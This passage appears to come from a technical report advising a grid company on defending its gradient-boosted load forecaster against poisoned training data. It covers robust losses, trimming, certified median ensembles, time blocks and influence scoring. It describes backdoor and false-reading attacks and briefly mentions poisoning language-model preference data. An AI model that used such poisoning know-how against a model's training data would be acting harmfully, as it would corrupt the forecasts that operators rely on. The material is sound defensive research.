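The experiments also show how the choice of threshold can make Huber loss ineffective. The simulated columns below give the error with 300 training rows and 10 features. The airfoil columns use noise measurements from aircraft wing sections and leave out the most extreme test errors. All the false targets were too high.

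| Loss | Simulated, clean | Simulated, 20% false | Airfoil, original | Airfoil, 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.00 | 3.53 | 1.72 | 12.7 |
| Huber, threshold at the 90th percentile of residuals | 1.01 | 3.49 | 1.67 | 12.5 |
| Huber, threshold from the median absolute deviation | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Absolute error | 1.08 | 1.45 | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| RRBoost | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 2.56 |

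When 20% of the targets are badly wrong, the 90th percentile of the residuals falls among the false rows, so the threshold b is about as large as the errors it should limit. The company should instead base b on the median absolute residual or on errors in its verified months. Part of the increase in the airfoil columns comes from ordinary noise, which Ju and Salibián-Barrera added along with the false targets.

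Aragón Mladosich and Croux found RRBoost and MM-XGBoost broadly similar in accuracy, with MM-XGBoost slightly ahead, but RRBoost took up to 100 times as long to train.

### Training on the rows that fit best

A different approach is to leave the worst-fitting rows out of training. *Manipulating Machine Learning* proposes this for linear regression in a method called TRIM. It assumes that the training set contains n true rows and a known number of poisoned ones, then proceeds as follows:

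1. Fit the model to n randomly chosen rows.
2. Compute the residuals of all rows and keep the n smallest.
3. Refit the model to those rows, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

Here α is the number of poisoned rows divided by the number of true rows. For at least a fraction 1 − α of the true rows, the best possible solution of the trimming problem has an error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the original training loss. If α is 20%, the error is at most 1.25 times that loss on at least 80% of the true rows. The steps above may settle on a worse solution, so the proof does not cover what TRIM returns.

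TRIM nevertheless kept its mean squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, or below it, in tests on drug-dosage, loan and house-price data with up to 20% poison. Huber regression was much less reliable. In one attack on house prices, the poison raised a penalised linear regression's error to 60 times its original level, and switching to Huber regression made it another 3.3 times worse. The attacker had placed the poisoned rows close to the true data, so their residuals did not stand out. This is strong evidence that results with random outliers do not carry over to optimised poison.

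TRIM's main practical weakness is that it requires an estimate of the amount of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* found that test error rose both when the estimate was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean rows.

TRIM's guarantee does not extend to boosted trees, because they are grown greedily and don't find the model with the lowest loss. They can also memorise a false target, which makes its residual small, so trimming keeps the row. The grid company could reduce this memorisation by using few, shallow trees in the early passes, or avoid relying on memorised targets by computing residuals on held-out blocks. Trimming a row with a false target would still leave the false reading in the features of the next 168 rows, as a lag in 25 of them and as part of the rolling mean in all of them.

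### What λ does to a small poisoned leaf

The setting λ matters most in small leaves. The table shows how much of a leaf's mean residual the model learns in 20 rounds with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, if the same rows share a leaf in every round.

| Rows in the leaf | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 86% | 75% | 29% |
| 100 | 88% | 85% | 64% |

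Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the model memorise a single false row much more slowly and hardly affects a leaf of 100 rows. It also makes the algorithm less likely to isolate the false row. In the earlier node of 200 rows, isolating a residual of 100 MW gained as much as separating the true pattern when λ was 1. When λ is 10, isolating the residual gains about 430, while separating the true pattern gains about 2,270.

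A higher λ does little against a group of false rows. In the backdoor example, the gain from separating the 25 poisoned rows falls only from about 112,900 to 82,100. With enough rounds, a single false row in its own leaf also regains its full effect, so a higher λ works best with early stopping.

*Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) argues that λ should grow in proportion to the number of rows in a leaf. This makes the method consistent with its theory, but under squared loss it would shrink all leaves by the same factor and remove the extra protection that a fixed λ gives small leaves. A company worried about isolated false targets may therefore prefer the usual fixed λ.

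### Learning rate, leaf size and row sampling

Under squared loss, a lower learning rate only delays the damage in a poisoned leaf. Ju and Salibián-Barrera tried rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 in one simulated setting and found that smaller rates lowered the prediction error but needed many more rounds. This result supports using a small rate in general, but it does not show that a small rate removes poison.

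Larger leaves dilute a false target and work well with a robust loss. In a leaf of 100 rows with b = 34 MW, an error of 1,000 MW in one target shifts the forecast by about 0.3 MW, compared with 10 MW under squared loss. XGBoost's minimum child weight is a threshold on the sum of second derivatives, so under a robust loss it can require far more rows than its value suggests.

Evidence on tree size is limited. Ju and Salibián-Barrera tried trees with up to three levels of splits, and the deepest usually did worst, but this could reflect the simple relations in their simulations. In the insurance experiments by Kühlem and colleagues, smaller trees resisted the backdoor better in one model but were somewhat less accurate on clean data.

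Row sampling, which grows each tree on a random share of the table, gives little protection. With a share of one half, the false row appears in only half of the trees, but there it shares its leaf with about half as many true rows, so it pulls the leaf's value nearly twice as far. With λ = 1, the average correction in the 20-row example falls only from 4.8 MW to 4.5 MW. The trees still add up to one forecast, unlike in methods that train separate models and take the median of their forecasts.

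Row sampling may help more against a backdoor. If 25 rows are poisoned and each tree trains on a random half of the table, only about 0.2% of trees receive 20 or more poisoned rows. With a minimum of 20 rows per leaf, the poisoned rows must then share a leaf with true rows in nearly every tree. This weakens the trigger, but the earlier calculations for shared leaves suggest that some of its effect may remain. No experiment discussed here tests row sampling against a poisoned forecaster.

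### Early stopping on trusted data

Early stopping trains more trees than necessary and keeps the number that gives the lowest error on validation data. It can limit the effect of poisoning because the trees usually learn the daily cycle before they isolate individual false rows. But if the validation rows contain the same false pattern, learning that pattern lowers the validation error and training continues.

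The grid company could use its verified February and March readings for early stopping and keep January for the final test. It should compute the lags for the first week of February from verified January readings. It can also use February and March to choose b, λ and leaf size, although settings that suit late winter may not suit summer.

Without verified data, the validation loss should be robust. Suppose 2,160 validation rows have a root mean squared error of 25 MW and one target is then wrong by 1,000 MW. That row accounts for about 43% of the new mean squared error, so one false reading may largely determine the chosen number of trees. Ju and Salibián-Barrera expected outliers in their validation data, so they used the robust scale of the residuals in stage one and Tukey's loss in stage two. A median absolute error would be simpler, but it would barely reflect errors on rare cold evenings.

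Even with perfect validation data, early stopping can fail to keep out two kinds of poisoning. A false pattern that covers many rows, such as 100 similar evenings cut by 10%, has a large gain, so the trees may learn it before training stops. A backdoor does not raise the error on clean validation rows, so training can continue until the trees have learned the trigger.

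## Training on separate parts of the data to bound the damage

A robust loss or a larger minimum leaf size can reduce the damage from the attacks a company has tried, but a better attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that limits the damage from any attack that changes no more than a given number of rows. The usual way to obtain one is to train many models on separate parts of the data, so that one false row can corrupt only one model.

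### The median of many submodels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, divide the training rows into T separate parts, where T is odd, and train one submodel on each part. The forecast is the median of the T submodel forecasts. To push the median above a chosen limit, an attacker has to push more than half of the submodels above it. The number of corrupted submodels that the median is certain to withstand is

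R = (submodels within the limit) − ⌈T/2⌉

where ⌈T/2⌉ is half of T, rounded up.

Suppose the grid company has 101 submodels and wants to be sure that a forecast does not exceed 1,350 MW. If 80 submodels forecast 1,350 MW or less, R is 80 − 51 = 29. Even if an attacker corrupts 29 of those 80, the other 51 keep the median within the limit. The calculation for a lower limit is the same, and for a range, R is the smaller of the two results.

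The proof assumes that changing one row is enough to make its submodel forecast anything. This is fairly realistic with squared loss and false targets that can be arbitrarily large, but pessimistic when the attacker can change each reading by only 10%. Because it assumes this worst case, the proof holds regardless of the data, the algorithm or the attacker's knowledge.

The proof also requires that the submodels share nothing computed from the whole archive. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore did not standardise the features of their ensembles, and fixed the random seed so the same rows always produce the same submodel. The grid company would have to compute histogram bins and starting values separately for each part, and choose its settings on verified data. Screening against a seasonal pattern estimated from the whole archive would also invalidate the proof, because one false reading could change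 which rows the other submodels receive.

The certificate is still useful if the archive already contains false readings when the company trains on it, as it may. It applies to every dataset that differs from the current one in at most R rows, which includes the clean archive if the attacker changed at most R rows. In that case, if the company sets its limits 50 MW above and below its own forecast, the certificate means that training on the clean archive would have given a forecast within those limits.

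### Counting the changes each submodel can withstand

A tighter version gives each submodel a number r, the fewest changed rows that could push its forecast past the limit. An attacker would corrupt the weakest submodels first, so

R = (sum of the smallest r values) − 1

The number of submodels in the sum is the number within the limit minus ⌈T/2⌉ plus 1, which is 30 in the example. R is 29, as before, if every r is 1, and 59 if every r is 2.

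Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient general method for finding r, so they retrained each submodel with each of its rows left out in turn. If no single deletion pushes the forecast past the limit, r is at least 2. The grid company would need about 17,450 training runs for this, or roughly five hours at one second each.

This check assumes a more limited attacker, who can delete rows but not insert or alter them. Falsifying a load reading alters rows, so the company could not rely on the higher R.

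Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested overlapping submodels, cutting the data into smaller pieces and training several submodels on each piece. This often raised the number of changes they could certify. With overlap, calculating R exactly is a hard optimisation problem, and they allowed the software up to 20 minutes per calculation.

### Results with XGBoost and linear submodels

The experiments used five regression datasets and assigned rows to submodels at random. A prediction counted as guaranteed if it was certain to stay within 15% of the true price, three years of the true life expectancy or 3 °C of the true temperature. The table shows the results when the attacker changes roughly 1% of the rows. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

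| Dataset | Submodel | Rows changed | Accurate with one model, no attack | Guaranteed, separate parts | Guaranteed, overlapping and weighted (deletions only) | Guaranteed, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | XGBoost | 20 of 2,600 | 90.4% | 51.8% | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| Life expectancy | XGBoost | 30 of 2,600 | 92.7% | 46.6% | 52.9% | 28.5% |
| Austin house prices | XGBoost | 120 of 12,000 | 71.3% | 13.1% | 18.9% | 31.6% |
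| Diamond prices | Ridge | 450 of 48,000 | 73.6% | 0% | 17.9% | 10.7% |
| Temperature | Ridge | 2,400 of 308,000 | 85.9% | 0% | 9.9% | 20.5% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise their results as guarantees for up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training data is corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% is. The 50% figure comes from the overlapping, weighted ensembles on the Ames and life-expectancy data, where the attacker could only delete rows. XGBoost on separate parts of the data came close to 50% without limiting the attacker to deletions. The 30% figure comes from a nearest-neighbour method on the Ames data, not from trees. That method predicts the median target of the half of the training rows most similar to the new case.

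The results were much weaker on the larger datasets. The temperature result had to be zero because 3,001 submodels trained on separate parts of the data can withstand at most 1,500 changes.

Training on small parts of the data also made XGBoost less accurate before any attack. On the Ames data, the share of accurate predictions fell from 90.4% with one model to 83.8% with 25 submodels, 71.2% with 125 and 63.4% with 251, where each submodel trained on only about ten rows. Ridge regression on the temperature data stayed at about 86% even with 3,001 submodels, but each of these had about 100 rows, so the comparison does not show that linear models lose less accuracy when trained on small parts. The median was at least as accurate as the mean in 15 of 20 comparisons, so using it did not cause the drop.

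### One false reading among randomly assigned rows

A lag table weakens the certificate because one false reading touches 169 rows. If the grid company assigns rows to 101 submodels at random, those rows reach about 82 of them:

101 × [1 − (100/101)^169] ≈ 82

With R = 29, the certificate does not cover even one falsified reading. Assigning rows by a hash, a number computed from a row's contents, is worse because a changed row can leave one submodel and enter another, so one reading could affect about 98 submodels. If the company assigned rows by time stamp and dropped the rolling mean, each reading would affect 26 rows, and the certificate would cover one falsified reading but not two.

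No other equal division of the table can fully solve this. An attacker who alters 52 readings at least 169 hours apart affects 8,788 rows, more than half of the table. Those rows must belong to more than half of the submodels, so a certificate can never cover more than 51 scattered readings, fewer than the 100 allowed in the company's threat statement.

### Dividing the archive by time

Blocks of consecutive hours give much better protection than random assignment. With 101 blocks, each covers about 173 hours. A false reading affects consecutive rows, so it corrupts at most two neighbouring blocks. If the median can withstand 29 corrupted submodels, it can withstand 14 false readings anywhere in the archive, whatever their size.

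It can withstand many more altered readings if they are close together. The 90-day meter attack alters 2,160 readings and affects 2,328 consecutive rows, which lie in at most 15 of the 101 blocks. The certificate covers this attack, although it would not cover 15 scattered readings.

However, each submodel trains on only about a week of data. The next table shows the effect of using fewer, longer blocks if about 80% of the submodels remain within the limit.

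| Blocks | History per submodel | Submodels within the limit | R | Scattered readings covered | Submodels reached by the 90-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 days | 80 | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| 51 | 14 days | 41 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 29 days | 20 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 13 | 56 days | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 145 days | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every row except the last covers the 90-day attack. For scattered readings, protection falls quickly as the blocks get longer.

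Longer blocks should also make the submodels more accurate, which would offset part of this loss. Suppose the upper limit is 50 MW above the true load and submodel errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If week-long submodels have a typical error of 100 MW, about 70 of the 101 fall below the limit, R is 19 and the certificate covers nine readings. If month-long submodels have a typical error of 25 MW, about 24 of the 25 fall below it, R is 11 and the certificate covers five. These error sizes are illustrative, and the company would have to use its verified months to measure how block length affects accuracy.

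The company could also remove the rows at the start of each block whose features use readings from the previous block, so that each reading would affect only one submodel. With 25 blocks and R = 7, this would remove 23% of the rows, and the certificate would cover seven scattered readings instead of three. With 101 blocks, it would remove 97% of the rows.

Seasons cause a more serious problem. A boosted model trained on a week in July has no leaves that would let it forecast 1,300 MW on a January evening. Winter weeks make up about a quarter of the archive, so perhaps 25 of the 101 submodels could forecast above a lower limit of 1,250 MW. The median exceeds that limit only if at least 51 submodels do. The median would therefore be too low even without an attack, and the company would have no certificate for the hours that the attacker in its threat statement wants to change.

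One remedy is to assign weeks to the submodels in rotation. With 13 submodels, each would receive every thirteenth week, or about eight weeks, with roughly two from each season. A single false reading would still reach at most two submodels, but the 90-day attack would reach all 13, compared with three if each submodel had a continuous block of weeks. The company could also train the submodels to forecast the change in load from the same hour a day earlier. A submodel trained on summer weeks could then forecast winter load by adding its predicted change to the previous day's load. Demand may respond differently in winter, though, so the company should test this method before relying on it.

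If the forecaster is recursive, each submodel should run its own 24-hour forecast before the company takes the median at each hour. If the company instead feeds the median back into all the submodels, even a small shift in the first hour changes every submodel's inputs for the second, and the number of corrupted submodels no longer bounds the damage.

### Limiting how long an attack lasts

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures attacks by time instead of by the number of changed samples. An attack's duration is the time from its first poisoned sample to its last, and its earliness is the time from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection. In each period, such as a month, the defender trains a new model on data from the latest n periods and predicts by a majority vote of the latest k models. An attack lasting τ periods can affect at most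 τ + n − 1 of these models, regardless of how many samples it poisons.

The method was designed for classification, and its test was built from 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories. A load forecaster could take the median forecast instead of a vote.

For example, the grid company could train overlapping models on three months each and take the median forecast of the latest 21. A 90-day attack can extend over four calendar months, and the lag features can carry it into a fifth, so it could reach 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 models. The certificate would cover the attack only if at least 18 of the 21 models were within the limit. With 25 separate month-long blocks, the attack reaches five submodels, and 18 of 25 would be enough. Each overlapping model trains on three times as much history, but a larger share of the models must be within the limit.

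Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot poison data dated outside the period of the attack. This assumption holds for an intruder who controls a meter for 90 days, but not for someone with the archive password. Training on the protected monthly backups would make it hold for both.

### Forest ensembles without a certificate

Some ensemble defences aim to reduce damage in practice without proving a limit on it. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, train up to 21 random forests on separate parts of a table and predict by majority vote. The method first groups rows by a hash of their features, then deals rows from every group to each forest in turn, so that the forests receive equally large and varied samples.

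In their tests on two-class problems, random label flips seriously harmed a single random forest, but even the smallest ensemble gave protection. Random changes to features had almost no effect on a single forest. The hash ignores the label, so flipping a label leaves the row in its group. A false load reading, however, also changes the features of later rows and could move many of them to other forests. The good results with label flips therefore may not carry over to a lag table.

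Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, assign rows to models according to how suspicious the rows look. They score each row by its distance from the boundary between the two classes, from similar rows with the same and the opposite label, and from the centres of the two classes. The method then either spreads suspicious rows evenly across the models or sends the riskiest ones to a single model, which the others can outvote.

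They flipped between 2% and 11% of the labels in a spam dataset and measured recall, the share of the attacked class that a model correctly identifies. Sending the riskiest rows to one model raised recall by an average of 0.020 over a single undefended model, compared with 0.014 for hashing. This advantage grew as more labels were flipped. When at least 6% of the labels were false, the risk-based method achieved about 59% of the gain possible if the defender knew which rows were false, and hashing achieved 34%. Nine or 15 models worked best, depending on the attack.

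The method failed on the chemical dataset Musk2. Even when the defender knew which rows were false, average recall was 0.722 with an ensemble and 0.793 with a single undefended model. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to poisoned rows concentrated in a few regions. An attack on January evenings would be similarly concentrated.

The spam result is less convincing for a load forecaster for two further reasons. The researchers set the risk thresholds separately for each attack, which a company cannot do if it doesn't know the attack. The scores also depend on the whole training set, so one false row can change which parts of the data other rows are assigned to, and the simple count behind a certificate would then no longer apply.

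### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

No recent certificate appears to be designed for boosted-tree forecasts of time series. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes voting among models trained on different partitions or random samples of the data as the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. It also lists certificates for particular algorithms, including linear classifiers, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and graph neural networks.

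Newer research may reduce the number of parts needed. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each submodel can withstand, then uses those figures to find the fewest false labels that could change the vote. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, ten submodels with this information withstood up to 26.5% more false labels in the median case than 1,000 submodels without it.

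This would suit the grid company, which could then use fewer blocks and give each submodel more history. But the method covers only false labels, and the researchers applied it to neural networks and linear classifiers. For boosted regression trees, someone would first have to prove a bound on how far a limited number of false readings can move a submodel's forecast. A robust loss inside each submodel might lower that bound, but the bound would still have to be proved.

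Ensembles can also resist attacks too large for a certificate to cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested attacks that poisoned 10% of the data used to train language models on human preferences. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against an ensemble of 20. A certificate would probably have guaranteed nothing, because that much poison is likely to reach every part of the data. The grid company should therefore run its simulated attacks on both the block ensemble and its ordinary forecaster, and compare the results with the loss of accuracy on clean data.

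## Tracing a bad forecast to its training rows and removing them

Submodels trained on clean rows can outvote those trained on false ones, but the false readings stay in the archive and are used to train every later model. When a forecast looks wrong, the company can trace it to the training rows that influenced it. Influence estimation scores each row by estimating how much the forecast's loss would change if the company removed that row.

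### The repair procedure

Suppose the 18:00 forecasts on several January weekdays were about 50 MW too low. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Recompute the forecasts from verified recent readings. If the errors disappear, false inputs caused them and the training data may be sound.
2. Score every training row by its influence on the suspicious forecasts.
3. Add up the scores by reading or by period to find the readings that the worst rows share.
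4. Compare those readings with the protected backups and the transmission operator's record.
5. Correct false readings from that record, or mark them as missing.
6. Recompute every touched row, up to 169 for each reading, and retrain.
7. Compare the old and new models on trusted data.

Step 7 should use different forecasts from step 2. Removing the rows that most harmed ten forecasts will tend to improve those ten, even if every row was correct. The company could score rows using half of the suspicious evenings and test on the other half. It should also remove an equal number of similar readings that nobody suspects and retrain, to see how much the forecasts change when any data from those hours are removed.

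### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to score a row is to train the model again without it:

influence of row i = (loss without row i) − (loss with row i)

A negative score means the row made the forecast worse, so the company looks for the most negative scores. Scoring all 17,352 rows takes one training run per row, or about five hours at one second per run. The company can reuse those models to investigate other suspicious forecasts. To score a row against several forecasts at once, it adds the row's scores for those forecasts.

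Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that randomness in training can hide the effect of a single row. This matters if the forecaster samples rows or features at random. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

### Estimates that keep the trees fixed

Faster methods hold every split fixed and calculate only how removing a row would change the leaf values, so they miss any damage the row does by changing the splits.

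LeafRefit removes a row and recalculates all the leaf values. LeafInfluence, which Sharchilev and colleagues developed in 2018 along with LeafRefit, instead estimates how the leaf values would respond to a small increase in the row's weight. Under squared loss, and without the penalty λ, the change in one leaf value is

η × (a − S)/n

Here n is the number of rows in the leaf. If row i is in the leaf, a is its residual minus the leaf's mean residual; otherwise a is zero. S is the sum of the changes that earlier trees have made to the forecasts of the leaf's rows. Tracking S, the cascade described earlier, through every tree is slow. The influence is the total change in the suspicious forecast multiplied by that forecast's residual.

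BoostIn, which Brophy and colleagues adapted from a method for neural networks, leaves out S. It counts a tree only if the training row and the suspicious hour fall in the same leaf. Each such tree contributes

η × g_e × (g_i + h_i × w)/(H + λ)

where g_e is the gradient of the suspicious forecast after the tree, g_i and h_i are the row's derivatives before it, and w is the leaf value before scaling by η. (The published definition of the leaf value already includes η, but the derivative requires the unscaled value.) Under squared loss the contribution becomes

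η × r_e × (r_i − w)/(n + λ)

with r_e for the residual of the suspicious forecast and r_i for that of the training row.

### A BoostIn example with two trees

Suppose row A is a January evening whose target someone has cut by 130 MW. The actual load in the suspicious hour was 1,300 MW. In the first tree, that hour shares a leaf with A and with three true rows, B, C and D. (Real leaves are usually larger.) The four residuals add up to −125 MW, so with λ = 1 the value of w is −125/5 = −25 MW. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tree lowers the forecast from 1,262.5 to 1,260 MW, which leaves a residual of 40 MW. Row A contributes

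0.1 × 40 × (−130 + 25)/5 = −84

In the second tree, the hour shares a leaf with A, C and two other true rows, E and F. Now w is −20 MW, the forecast falls to 1,258 MW and its residual is 42 MW.

| Row | Residual, tree 1 | Contribution | Residual, tree 2 | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | −130 | −84.0 | −127.5 | −90.3 | −174.3 |
| B | 10 | 28.0 | Other leaf | 0 | 28.0 |
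| C | −10 | 12.0 | −7.5 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| D | 5 | 24.0 | Other leaf | 0 | 24.0 |
| E | Other leaf | 0 | 20 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| F | Other leaf | 0 | 15 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

Only row A has a negative total. Row C has negative residuals but a positive score, because without it the leaf values would be even lower.

The scores are approximate even when the splits stay the same. BoostIn estimates that removing A from the first tree would raise the forecast by 2.1 MW, while recalculating the leaf without A raises it by 2.6 MW. In a leaf of 20 rows, the estimate would be only about 5% too small.

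BoostIn needs the actual load for the suspicious hour. If the company doesn't have that value yet, it can leave r_e out of the formula and rank rows by how far they pushed the forecast down.

### How well the scores work

Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 tabular datasets, eight of them regression tasks, using LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. Besides the methods above, they included:

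- SubSample, which compares 4,000 models trained on random selections of 70% of the rows
- LeafInfSP, a simpler LeafInfluence that ignores how a row changes the forecasts of other rows
- TreeSim, which scores rows by how often they share leaves with the forecast, with more weight on small leaves
- TREX, which combines a similar measure with row weights from a simpler substitute model

The experiments used each method's ranking to alter or inspect the training data in five ways. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were so slow that they ran only on 13 smaller datasets.

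| Test | Share of rows altered or inspected | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rows that most helped one forecast | Up to 2% | LeafRefit, then BoostIn and LeafInfluence |
| Give those rows a chosen false target | Up to 2% | LeafRefit |
| Remove the rows that most helped a set of forecasts | Up to 50% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Give those rows random targets | Up to 50% | BoostIn |
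| Find rows with false targets | 5% to 30% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP, slightly ahead of ranking by loss |

The last test is closest to the grid company's problem. The researchers corrupted the targets of a random 40% of the training rows. In regression tasks, they replaced each of these targets with a random value between the lowest and highest in the data. They then scored the rows against a set of clean cases, inspected the worst-scoring 5% to 30% and corrected any false targets they found. Inspecting 30% of the rows could uncover at most three-quarters of the false targets.

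BoostIn and LeafInfSP ranked first, but inspecting the rows with the largest losses found about as many false targets. The company should therefore start with a list of large residuals, which takes almost no effort to produce. Unlike this list, BoostIn can pick out the rows that affect particular forecasts. The errors in the test were random and affected far more rows than an attacker is likely to control, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would find rare, deliberate changes.

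BoostIn was also about four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence. On 9,568 records of a power plant's hourly output, scoring every training row against one test case took 1.1 seconds with BoostIn, 57 minutes with leave-one-out retraining and 7.3 hours with LeafInfluence. Brophy and colleagues suggest that BoostIn could also help an attacker choose which rows to poison, since giving random targets to the rows it ranked highest did the most damage.

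### Why single-row scores miss groups

Leave-one-out retraining reliably found the most influential row but chose poor sets of rows to remove. In tests by Brophy and colleagues, removing its top two rows changed the test loss less, on average, than removing only the first. Removing a row can change the splits, and the effects of these changes may cancel out when several rows are removed. Methods that assume fixed splits avoid this noise and favour rows that resemble the suspicious case. Rescoring the remaining rows after each removal improved all the methods, but leave-one-out still fell behind BoostIn and LeafRefit as the sets grew.

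This weakness matters because poisoned rows usually affect the model as a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the influence of a group of related rows is often larger than the sum of their separate influences. Suppose 25 rows with a backdoor trigger are the only rows in a leaf, and their targets are 100 MW too low. Removing one leaves 24 with the same error, so the leaf's prediction barely changes and the removed row's leave-one-out score is close to zero.

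BoostIn has a similar problem. With λ = 1, w in that leaf is −96 MW and each poisoned row's residual is −100 MW, so r_i − w is only −4 MW. A lone false row with the same residual among 19 true ones would contribute about 30 times as much as each poisoned row does. TreeSim should be better at finding the group, because it looks for rows that share leaves with the suspicious hour and whose targets lie on the wrong side of the forecast. The 40% test included no such planted groups, so the company should first try both methods on a trigger it plants itself.

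### From rows to readings

A false reading is the target or a lag in 26 rows, so the score of any one row can miss part of its effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *TimeInf*, address this by scoring individual time points:

score of a reading = average influence of all the blocks of consecutive readings that contain it

Zhang and colleagues focus on linear autoregressive models, where a block's influence is the product of its own error, the test forecast's error and a measure of how similar their inputs are. BoostIn has much the same form under squared loss, but uses shared leaves to measure similarity. Zhang and colleagues report that their method detected anomalies better than existing methods on several real datasets, even though the training data contained the anomalies.

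For each reading, the grid company could add up the BoostIn scores of the 26 rows that contain it. None of the studies discussed here has tested this on boosted trees with lag features. If only row A has a bad score, that score adds the same amount to the totals for A's target, the 24 readings before it and the reading a week earlier. The totals can therefore identify a suspicious day but not the hour within it.

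Adding up row scores over longer periods may be more useful. Totals for each of the 104 weeks could expose a continuous attack. An attack on January evenings is spread over many weeks, so the company should also total the scores by month and hour of day, which gives 288 groups. If the archive records who last edited each reading, totals for each account could reveal even more.

The company can then test a whole group of readings by marking them as missing, rebuilding the table and retraining. At one second per run, testing all 104 weeks takes under two minutes and testing all 288 month-and-hour groups takes about five. Unlike BoostIn, retraining measures the joint effect of the group's readings and includes any changes in the splits.

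### True rows with bad scores

A row with a negative score pulled the forecast away from the actual load, but its reading may still be correct. Suppose a storm cut the power to part of the city one January evening, and the load fell from 1,300 to 1,000 MW. If that evening replaced row A in the first tree, with a residual of −300 MW, its contribution would be −209, compared with −84 for the falsified row A, so the correct reading would look more suspicious.

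Anomalous rows can also come from a change in the process that produces the data, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note. If a new factory adds 50 MW to the evening load, the forecasts will be too low and true readings from earlier winters will have negative scores, which can mislead the company about a whole season. Removing those readings may even improve the forecasts, so an improvement after retraining doesn't prove that the removed data were false.

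As with screening, the company needs an independent record to check whether the storm reading is real. If the operator's meters confirm it, the company should keep the reading, perhaps with a feature that marks power cuts. The trusted test data should also include some unusual hours, so that the company notices if its deletions have made forecasts for such hours worse.

### Deleting rows from a trained model

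Some methods remove rows from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, store the sums of first and second derivatives for every candidate split during training. To delete rows, their method subtracts those rows' contributions and recalculates the split gains from the root down. It keeps a node's split if it is still among the best 10% of candidates, and otherwise regrows that part of the tree. It then updates the leaf values.

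Deleting rows instead of retraining saves a lot of time only when the dataset is large. The table compares deletion times with the time LightGBM took to train from scratch, with every method running on a single processor thread.

| Dataset | Training rows | Delete one row | Delete 1% of rows | Train LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 15,000 | 0.01 s | 0.13 s | 0.20 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 5.5 million | 3.4 s | 81 s | 211 s |

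The grid company's table is about as large as the letter data, and one false reading affects 1% of its rows. The company would have to delete those rows and add corrected versions, so it would save little or no time over retraining. A hundred scattered readings affect 97% of the rows, so correcting them amounts to retraining. The method also has to be in place before training, because ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models do not store the sums it needs.

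Deletion only approximates full retraining. When Lin and colleagues deleted between 0.1% and 1% of the rows, the leaf values differed by 0.2% to 6% from values recalculated on the same trees. After they deleted 0.1% of the rows, the model agreed with a fully retrained one on 96% to almost 100% of test cases. A split chosen partly because of false rows can remain after their deletion if it is still among the best 10% of candidate splits. Full retraining avoids these problems, recalculates the starting value and histogram bins, and lets the company choose its settings again on clean data.

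### Removing a backdoor

Lin and colleagues also tested whether deletion removes a backdoor. They trained a classifier on clean data, then added rows in which a few features had a fixed value (the trigger) and the label was the attacker's class. They then deleted those rows. The table shows how often the model predicted the attacker's class when the trigger was present.

| Dataset | Clean model | After adding the backdoor | After deleting it |
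|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits (handwritten digits) | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter recognition | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on clean test data stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original model's throughout. The clean forest model has a high success rate because the test also counts cases that really belong to the attacker's class. Deletion removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, but the success rate remained slightly above the clean model's on all four datasets. The remaining difference could be a trace of the backdoor or ordinary variation between models.

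The test was easier than a real repair because the researchers knew exactly which rows to delete and had added the backdoor to a model already trained on clean data. A backdoor present from the start of training could have affected more of the splits.

Lin and colleagues tested deletion on two time series, global temperatures and web traffic, using the previous 15 values as inputs. They added the data in ten consecutive blocks, then deleted the blocks in reverse order. On the temperature data, the error fell from 0.0042 to 0.0018 as the model gained data and rose back to 0.0036 after the deletions. This suggests the method can work on lagged values, but neither series contained poisoned readings.

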